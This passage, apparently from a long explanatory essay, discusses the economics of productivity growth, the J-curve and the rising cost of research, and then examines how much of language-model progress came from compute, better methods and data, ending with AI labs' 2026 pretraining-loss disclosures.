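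Mokyr, Brynjolfsson and McAfee could accept nearly all of Gordon's figures for the past. They disagree with him about whether a decade of poor productivity growth is evidence about the next decade. Past American forecasts suggest that it is weak evidence. Official forecasters missed the revival in 1997, and Jorgenson and colleagues missed the slowdown ten years later, both by projecting growth close to the recent rate.

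AI has since changed some participants' views, though less than its technical progress might suggest. Cowen wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 counted as artificial general intelligence, but that year he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because slow-changing activities such as government, health care and education would hold the economy back. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, Thiel compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and was unsure whether it would end the stagnation. Brynjolfsson was the most optimistic, arguing in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the United States was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI.

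### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Free services such as search engines and online maps add little to measured output, so technology may have kept improving without the gains appearing in the statistics. This would explain the slowdown only if measurement got worse around 2004. If statisticians had missed half a percentage point of growth every year since 1980, measured productivity growth would be too low by the same amount before and after 2004, and the slowdown would be just as large.

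In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown. He calculated that annual output would have been at least $3 trillion higher without it. Published estimates of the unmeasured benefits of internet technology fell far short of that amount. To produce even a modest share of the missing output, the industries behind this technology would have had to grow several times as fast as the official data showed. The slowdown was also no larger in countries that made or used more digital technology, where the most output from free digital services should have gone unmeasured. Later data in Syverson (2022), *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

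*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), by David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, examined the price indexes. They found that official statistics understated improvements in IT hardware, and that for some products the error had grown. But the United States made much more of its own hardware between 1995 and 2004 than it did later, so correcting the prices added more to output growth in the earlier period and made the slowdown in labour productivity worse. They also argued that a free map or a better phone mostly helps people in their own time, which improves welfare but doesn't mean that businesses are getting more from their inputs.

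These arguments seem to settle the matter for the errors they cover. Boppart and Li (2021) surveyed the literature in *Productivity slowdown* and also concluded that measurement error was unlikely to explain the slowdown in TFP. However, Syverson's tests of consumer benefits and the corrected hardware prices do not address unrecorded investment that firms make in themselves.

### The productivity J-curve

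A firm that installs new software also has to retrain its staff, change who does what and rewrite its procedures. These efforts create intangible capital, assets without physical form that raise output for years. Official statistics count purchased software as investment but miss most of the rest. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this omission distorts measured TFP in a predictable way whenever a general-purpose technology spreads. General-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers, have uses across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

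A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. The firm moves some of them to reorganising its work around a new computer system. Each year a worker spends reorganising creates one unit of intangible capital, which never wears out and adds 0.2 units of goods in every later year. Statisticians count the workers and the goods but not the reorganisation.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Intangible capital at start of year | Goods produced | Change in measured TFP |
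|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 91 | −4.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 98 | +7.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 104 | +6.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 104 | 0 |

In year 2, 90 workers make 90 units and the intangible capital adds 0.2 × 5 = 1. Measured TFP falls for two years because the firm seems to get less from the same staff. It then rises above its starting level because the firm uses uncounted capital. Complete accounts would count the reorganisation as output when it happens and as capital afterwards, and would show no change in TFP. If a technology does raise efficiency, the same error is added to the true gain.

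Across a whole economy, the error in TFP growth is approximately

measured − true TFP growth = (income share of intangible capital × its growth) − (intangible investment as a share of output × its growth)

Measured growth is too low while intangible investment grows quickly, and too high once the accumulated stock grows faster than new investment. If the stock and new investment eventually grow at the same steady rate, the errors in growth cancel, even though firms still make unmeasured investments.

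Michael Kiley, then at the Federal Reserve, had made a similar argument in 1999. After accounting for the disruption that new computers cause, he found that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s and would increase it only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated this transitional disruption, because firms need training and support long after they install computer systems.

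Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate how much intangible investment accompanies computers. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of its training and organisation. Earlier research had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. In their 2021 paper, after adjusting for intangibles related to hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

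That is a large correction to the level of TFP, but it doesn't remove the slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), a working version of the paper, tested this using estimates they later revised for publication. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 per cent in 2005–17. With the adjustment it fell by more, from 2.53 to 0.85 per cent, because intangible investment had also been growing quickly in the 1990s. The J-curve therefore suggests that computers did more than the statistics show, but it gives less support to the claim that progress never slowed after 2004.

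### Evidence against the J-curve

Both the J-curve and stagnation predict a period of slow productivity growth, so observing one cannot distinguish between them. But the J-curve formula also implies that measured TFP should rise faster than true TFP once growth in intangible investment falls below growth in the intangible stock. Without a prediction like this, supporters could always say that the gains were still to come, and no data could count against them. The theory would fail for a particular technology if firms finished reorganising around it and years later still produced no more from their measured inputs than similar firms that had never adopted it.

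The computer boom offers a partial test of the J-curve. Fernald found that TFP in industries that used IT intensively grew unusually fast in the early 2000s, after IT spending had slowed, as the J-curve predicts. But Jorgenson and colleagues listed other explanations for the gains of those years, including stronger competition and a temporary effect of the business cycle.

Direct records of what firms spend on reorganisation would be more decisive. The working version assumed that each dollar of hardware or software was worth $10 to a firm, so $9 of every $10 was missing from the accounts. If payroll records and surveys showed that firms spent only $1 or $2 on training and reorganisation for each dollar of computer investment, most of the correction would disappear. Stock prices alone cannot settle this, because investors also pay more for firms with monopoly power and sometimes overpay for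 technology firms in general. The working version used the same method for research spending, and those estimates varied greatly from year to year with the market.

Brynjolfsson has publicly bet Gordon that output per hour in American businesses outside farming will grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year, on average, from 2020 to 2029. If Brynjolfsson wins, Gordon's forecast for the decade will have been too low, but the J-curve could still be wrong, because Brynjolfsson could also win if a technology raised productivity as soon as firms bought it, without any reorganisation.

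## Moore's law and the rising cost of research

From the early 1970s into the 2010s, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculations) on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A steady growth rate therefore does not rule out stagnation, since the research needed to sustain it may be rising.

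### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is calculated as growth divided by the number of effective researchers, so it is a residual, like total factor productivity (TFP). The OECD explains that the number of effective researchers is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by scientists' wages. This is the number of scientists a budget could pay for if it bought nothing else, not a headcount. If a hypothetical chipmaker triples its R&D budget from $100 million to $300 million while a scientist's pay rises from $100,000 to $150,000, its effective researchers only double, from 1,000 to 2,000.

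The number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily every two years. The effective number of researchers in the chip industry increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. An essay in the magazine Asterisk summarises the other results. Yields of major American crops grew about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has increased about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. In medicine, they measured the years of life saved by lower death rates and found that research productivity had fallen for heart disease and several kinds of cancer.

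In a follow-up cited by the research blog Nintil, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

### Why steady growth needs more and more research

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. American research expanded enormously without any such effect. In 1995 Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation that fits this better:

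new ideas per year = δ · H · A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of ideas, H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · H · A^(−β)

Romer's model is the case where β is zero. When β is between zero and one, a larger stock of ideas helps each researcher find more new ones, but less than in proportion to the stock. When β is above one, each researcher finds fewer new ideas as the stock grows. In both cases A^(−β) shrinks as A grows, so growth stays constant only if H grows at β times the growth rate of A. In the chip industry H grew about 7 per cent a year and A grew 35 per cent, so β was about 0.2.

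Long-run growth therefore equals the growth rate of H divided by β. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, and so ultimately on population.

If H stops growing, progress slows gradually. With H constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year, and so

growth rate after t years = g / (1 + β · g · t)

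where g is the growth rate at the moment research effort levels off. For chips, β · g is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. Growth would halve after about 14 years, so that transistor numbers doubled every four years instead of every two. Chips would by then hold 32 times as many transistors as at the start, compared with about 150 times had research effort kept growing. After 43 years, growth would be a quarter of its original rate.

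### What counts as an idea

The finding that research productivity fell depends on measuring progress in percentages. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period if each idea increases the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

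Jones's equation is consistent with both figures. With β at about 0.2, a one per cent larger stock of ideas raises the yearly flow of new ones by about 0.8 per cent. After the stock has grown a millionfold, each researcher adds far more transistors a year but increases the stock by a much smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That claim is narrower than the one in their actual title, but it is the relevant one for estimating what the next doubling will cost.

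Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues changed their definition between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured gains in chips and crops in percentages but gains in life expectancy in years, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. The inconsistency is real, but it changes the conclusion less than Guzey and colleagues suggest. Crop yields also rose in roughly straight lines, and research productivity in crops fell whether gains are measured in bushels or percentages. For life expectancy, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 when gains are measured in percentages. Guzey and colleagues instead find that it rose by a factor of 1.2, but they assume that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, which builds the growing difficulty into the definition of an idea.

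### Wages, ability and delays

Dividing R&D spending by wages could understate the growth of research effort, because if scientists earn more after becoming more skilled, none of that improvement counts as extra research. For this reason, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, adjust spending for consumer prices instead. But skilled pay has generally risen faster than consumer prices, so their adjustment would make measured research effort grow faster and steepen the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

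Researchers' average ability could also have fallen as research expanded and drew in people less suited to it. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Ekerdt and Wu in which this lowers research productivity, but only temporarily. Falling ability may explain part of the national decline in research productivity, but it could explain the whole decline in chip research only if the average researcher in 2014 was about one-eighteenth as able as the average researcher in 1971.

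Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise comparing each year's growth with the same year's research, since research adds to a stock of knowledge that brings benefits over many years and can lose its value. A constant delay would not produce the decline in research productivity, however. If research effort grows 7 per cent a year and takes ten years to affect growth, using the effort from ten years earlier halves the input in every year and leaves the trend unchanged. Loss of value matters more, particularly in farming, where pests adapt to resistant crops and some research only maintains existing yields.

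### New fields that replace old ones

Research on a single product may become less productive while research as a whole does not. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist working a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or vacuum tubes. An economist who measured falling research productivity in vacuum tubes would have learned nothing about the transistor, which made them obsolete.

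Bloom and colleagues respond with figures for the whole economy. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, national research productivity should have held steady, but it fell by about 5 per cent a year. National figures have the opposite weakness, because the economy may have spread its researchers over more products without putting more of them on each one. The product studies rule that out for chips and crops, where research effort on the same product rose many times over. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either is alone, but the national figures depend on TFP, which also reflects competition, regulation and measurement error.

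Fort and colleagues raise a related problem. TFP grew less than 2 per cent a year on average, so the national figures imply a β above 2.5, compared with 0.2 for chips. An equation that can take a different β for every field and period will fit almost any history, so it is a poor guide to a field where nobody has measured β.

### Evidence from patents and firms

To separate the discovery of ideas from their effect on growth, Fort and colleagues linked American patents to census records of private-sector firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among listed companies, which earlier researchers had often relied on. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, also rose relative to R&D. A one per cent increase in a firm's R&D was associated with 0.26 per cent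 more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. When a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. Growth from other sources fell, and Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. The *Asterisk* essay attributes the fall to markets in which the most productive firms win customers from weaker ones less readily than before.

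Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer another explanation. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of R&D in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They also infer that rivals now make innovations obsolete sooner. A firm can then earn a high return on research partly by taking sales from competitors, which adds less to national output than to the firm's revenue.

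These findings seriously challenge the national estimate, because a β above one implies that each researcher finds fewer new ideas as knowledge accumulates, yet patents per R&D dollar have risen. They challenge the result for chips much less. With β at 0.2, Jones's equation predicts that each researcher will produce more new ideas over time, while the percentage growth from a fixed number of researchers declines. Fort and colleagues note that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock. Inflation-adjusted R&D roughly tripled over the period they studied, so in Romer's model the growth rate of ideas should have tripled too. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since firms keep some inventions secret.

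### Cheaper chips and AI compute

Chip research matters to AI directly, because each dollar spent on computing buys more operations as chips improve. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built a model in which this is the main force behind AI progress:

AI research output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

K is the computing power of the American stock of computers and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. The exponents come from the accounts of the R&D services industry, where employees receive about 80 per cent of the income. Douglas and Verstyuk assume, as Solow did, that each input earns what it adds to output. Computing power that doubles every two years then contributes 0.2 × 35 = 7 per cent a year, enough to double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents doubled. A one per cent increase in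 researchers raises output four times as much as the same increase in computing power, but computing power grew so much faster that it contributed more.

The model fits several decades of papers and patents better than it fits what AI systems can do. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine-learning test scores doubled every two and a half to three years. One likely reason is the model's assumption that AI research uses a constant share of the country's computing power. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022, so AI's share was probably growing quickly.

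Douglas and Verstyuk found that the country's total computing power grew almost entirely because prices fell, with only modest growth in spending. Falling prices explain less of the growth in compute used to train leading AI models. Douglas and Verstyuk cite estimates by Sevilla and colleagues (2022) that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010, and every six months between 2010 and 2022. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years, cheaper chips account for about three-quarters of the growth in the first period and only a quarter in the second. For the largest models, whose compute doubled every ten months from late 2015, the share is about two-fifths. These figures are rough because chip prices did not fall at a constant rate. Most of the remainder must have come from bigger budgets and longer training runs. AI can use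 a growing share of the world's computers for a while, but this source of growth is limited.

### When research effort grows much faster

Moore's law shows why a steady rate of improvement in AI, even in algorithmic efficiency, would not establish that AI research was as productive as before if research effort had multiplied. The faster research effort has been growing, the more quickly progress slows once that growth stops. On a steady path in Jones's model, β · g equals the growth rate of research effort, so the time it takes for the rate of progress to halve after effort levels off is one divided by that growth rate, whatever the value of β. For chips, with effort growing 7 per cent a year, this was about 14 years. In a hypothetical field that had settled into steady progress while doubling its research effort every year, it would be about 17 months.

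AI research may not be on such a path. If its budgets began to rise steeply only recently, progress would still be speeding up towards its steady rate, and halting that rise would slow progress less abruptly. A halt would also have a less abrupt effect if researchers often duplicate one another's work, because extra effort would then contribute less. Either way, a field that doubles its effort every year would take just over four years to match the 18-fold increase that took the chip industry four decades.

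## Language-model training: how much came from compute and how much from better methods

In roughly the decade to 2023, developers increased the compute used to train language models about ten-millionfold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 over the same period. Effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, therefore grew by about 11.3 powers of ten. Raw compute supplied seven of those, or some 62 per cent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They found gains approaching that size only when they extrapolated to very large training runs.

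### Efficiency as a residual

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for hundreds of language models and fitted a scaling law in which a model's date matters as well as its size and training data. In simplified form, with logarithms to base ten,

log (loss above the floor) = constant − a × log (compute) − b × year

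The coefficient a measures how much the loss falls with more compute, and b measures how much it falls in a year with the same compute. A year of better methods therefore lowers the loss as much as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a). For example, if ten times the compute lowers the left side by 0.05 and a year lowers it by 0.025, a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The actual estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year.

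The year term is a residual, like TFP, and it can include some of the effect of compute, because models trained with more compute also tended to use newer methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain about tenfold. That would leave a 2,200-fold gain over the same period, which is still large but works out to roughly twofold a year.

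Loss on a fixed text also says little about the later stages of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability from test results instead, with a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Since many models take several of the same tests, the overlaps put easy and hard tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

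This fit uses neither dates nor compute, so researchers can compare the capability estimates it produces with both. Epoch AI did so and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This figure is higher than the earlier estimate partly because the test scores include gains from later training, which the earlier estimate left out. It also covers more recent models. Some of the difference may not reflect real progress, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it better at much else.

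Other estimates fall between threefold and sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold that other researchers derived from the falling cost of using open models. Their similarity is only mildly reassuring, because a company's training efficiency and its customers' costs can change at different rates.

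Estimates are much higher when they measure how little compute later developers need to match a capability level that an earlier model reached. Some imply gains of 16-fold to 26-fold a year. One objection is that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 inflate the figure, because if the first model to reach a level used far more compute than necessary, the next one to match it seems to reflect a large advance in methods. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the rates were about as high at capability levels where no such models appeared. But later models are also more likely to have been trained on the test questions and to have had training in reasoning. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can copy methods already shown to work.

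### Compute's share of the growth

Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency grows e-fold a year, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 4.1 ÷ (ln 4.1 + ln e)

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.2× | 78% | 22% |
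| 3× | 12.3× | 56% | 44% |
| 6× | 24.6× | 44% | 56% |

The threefold and sixfold rates are Ho and colleagues' two estimates, and 1.5-fold is close to what Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for small models. Compute accounts for more than half of the growth if efficiency grows less than 4.1-fold a year, so plausible estimates fall on both sides of an even split. The much higher rates for catching up do not belong in this calculation because they describe followers, while the 4.1-fold growth in compute describes successively larger models.

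If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still triple every year on the middle row's figures. This assumes that better methods save as much compute on a model of constant size as on ever larger ones.

### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model's settings after each prediction; normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a manageable range; and the way the model represents word order.

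Most of the changes saved little compute. Changes to normalisation and the optimiser helped most, but each cut the compute needed by less than half. The choice among common learning-rate schedules, which reduce the size of the model's adjustments during training, made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM carries forward a compressed summary of the text it has read, whereas a Transformer can consult any earlier part of the text directly. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Combining the gains reported in separate papers is therefore likely to overstate the total.

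Some innovations were too hard to test in this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, improved efficiency about twofold. Better data improved it about threefold, and better ways of splitting text into pieces about 1.6-fold. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold figure is 290 times larger than this total.

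### Improvements that grow with scale

They attribute most of the gap to scale-dependent improvement, meaning better methods whose benefit grows with the compute used. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

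A simple scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose that with compute C the old method leaves a loss of a · C^(−p) above the floor, and the new method leaves b · C^(−q). Let f be the efficiency gain, so that the new method needs only C/f to match the old method with C. Setting the two losses equal gives

f = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents p and q are equal, C drops out and the new method reduces compute by the same factor at every size. If q is larger, that factor, f, grows without limit as compute increases. With hypothetical exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, f rises as the cube root of compute, so a method that reduces compute by a factor of 5 in one experiment reduces it by a factor of 50 in a training run a thousand times larger.

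Most innovations did not have this effect. The researchers built a second Transformer without four improvements that came into use after 2017, and its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern Transformer's. Those improvements therefore saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. Earlier evidence on whether a model's design can change the exponent was mixed. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little effect, while Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech.

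The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it was better to increase both tenfold, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but diverge in larger runs. Unlike the switch to Transformers, the correction cost almost nothing to adopt, but it brought little benefit to developers who trained only small models.

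Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

*Source: Gundlach and colleagues. The gains are rounded, and the last two shares follow from them.*

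The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and the total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. Better data, which the total excludes, could explain part of the remaining gap. But for someone who trained models with only 10^16 operations, methods might have improved just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware from a decade of Moore's law.

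The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 runs were more than a million times larger. If the gap between the exponents is one third, the gain grows as the cube root of compute, so a millionfold increase in compute multiplies it by 100. A gap a quarter wider would multiply it by more than 300, and one a quarter narrower by about 30. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by this much in both directions, and the two changes in method still supplied most of the reconstructed gain. The 88 per cent figure is therefore much less certain than the broader finding that gains were concentrated in a few changes.

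The LSTMs may also have underperformed because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, as happened with an older optimiser that many had thought unsuitable for Transformers. But their study could also understate progress, because it covers innovations only up to 2023. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a sceptical account of algorithmic progress, lists improvements in more recent open models and estimates that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency by itself.

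### Choosing a reference model

When the gain from a new method depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year but never changes the method. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63 per cent a year, because the advantage over LSTMs widens as the models get larger, while its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

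With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, compute accounts for 74 per cent of the growth in effective compute in the LSTM comparison, and methods account for 26 per cent. In the Transformer comparison, compute accounts for all of it. Both results are arithmetically correct, but the developer has discovered no new methods. If compute stopped growing, all progress would stop, including the 26 per cent attributed to better methods.

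Changing the order of the calculation has a similar effect. Suppose that a new method is worth ten times the compute in a small training run and a thousand times in a run that is a million times larger. Adopting the method and making the larger run together multiply effective compute by a million times a thousand, or 10^9. If the method is counted first, it gives a tenfold gain, and compute supplies the other eight of the nine powers of ten, or 89 per cent. If the larger run is counted first, compute supplies only six of the nine, or 67 per cent. The remaining two powers of ten require both the method and the larger run, so the split depends on whether the method is valued with the old compute or the new, as Young found with capital in East Asia.

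More frequent comparisons reduce the problem. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at that scale. With only 10^25 operations, however, the new methods do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, so they are 2.5 times as efficient. On these invented numbers, compute's share of the progress is 48 per cent by the first measure and 60 per cent by the second, a much narrower range than when compute grows a millionfold between comparisons.

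Davidson guesses that AI companies already compare their methods every few months, so scale exaggerates their estimates only slightly. He may be right about the companies' internal figures, but the published estimate for 2012 to 2023 covers a far longer period, and the largest change in that period was a switch to a design whose advantage over its predecessor grew with scale.

Companies also struggle to recognise a scale-dependent improvement in advance. It may save little in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, and prove valuable only in a far more expensive run. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would hold back both the discovery and the use of such methods.

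### Better data as an uncounted input

Most measures of efficiency credit better training data to methods, even though companies pay to collect, filter and write it. Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and training recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. For models trained with 10^19 operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold.

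If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and would then account for 69 per cent of the growth in effective compute, with data accounting for 20 per cent and the design and training of the model for 11 per cent. These shares are only rough, because they combine efficiency gains in small runs with the growth in compute of much larger ones, and because the tests were noisy. Still, the result fits Abramovitz's remark about uncounted investment, since most of what looked like better methods came from data, which companies can buy.

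Other evidence suggests that better data had a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues (2024) in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although Li and colleagues' own collection achieved a tenfold gain. The value of better data may also change with scale. A carefully filtered collection that works well in a small training run could be too small for a large one, so a developer who needs far more text may have to accept some of lower quality.

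### Pretraining loss in 2026

AI companies seldom publish how well their models predict text. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published such figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed that developers use them to agree on common limits on AI development. He reported log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that a model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next.

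*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's measure, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent unnamed model about 0.76. Reversing the logarithm converts these losses into the typical probability that each model gave to the correct next fragment, which rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined when the fall took place. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

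Pretraining had evidently not reached a limit. But Raschka wished the chart plotted loss against training compute instead of time, which would help to show whether OpenAI's improvement came from larger runs or better methods. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that it came from both. On this account, OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years while its research continued. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of new methods at once and also used the computing capacity it had acquired in the meantime. This would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any sudden increase in the rate of discovery. The explanation is plausible, though it relies partly on informed guesses about which models shared a pretraining run. Others suspect that AI has begun to speed up the research.

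Measurement may also have affected the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide earlier progress and make the curve look too flat before 2026. If the later models split text in the same way, the change would not explain the fall after that. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

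Even with perfect data, converting a fall in loss into effective compute requires knowing the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged. If loss above the floor is inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of effective compute, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 took about 33 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.4, and about 750 times as much with a floor of 0.6.

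Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). The curve runs from the first Claude model to recent internal ones, and it also falls over time. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, not its levels, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

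### Similar loss, different capability

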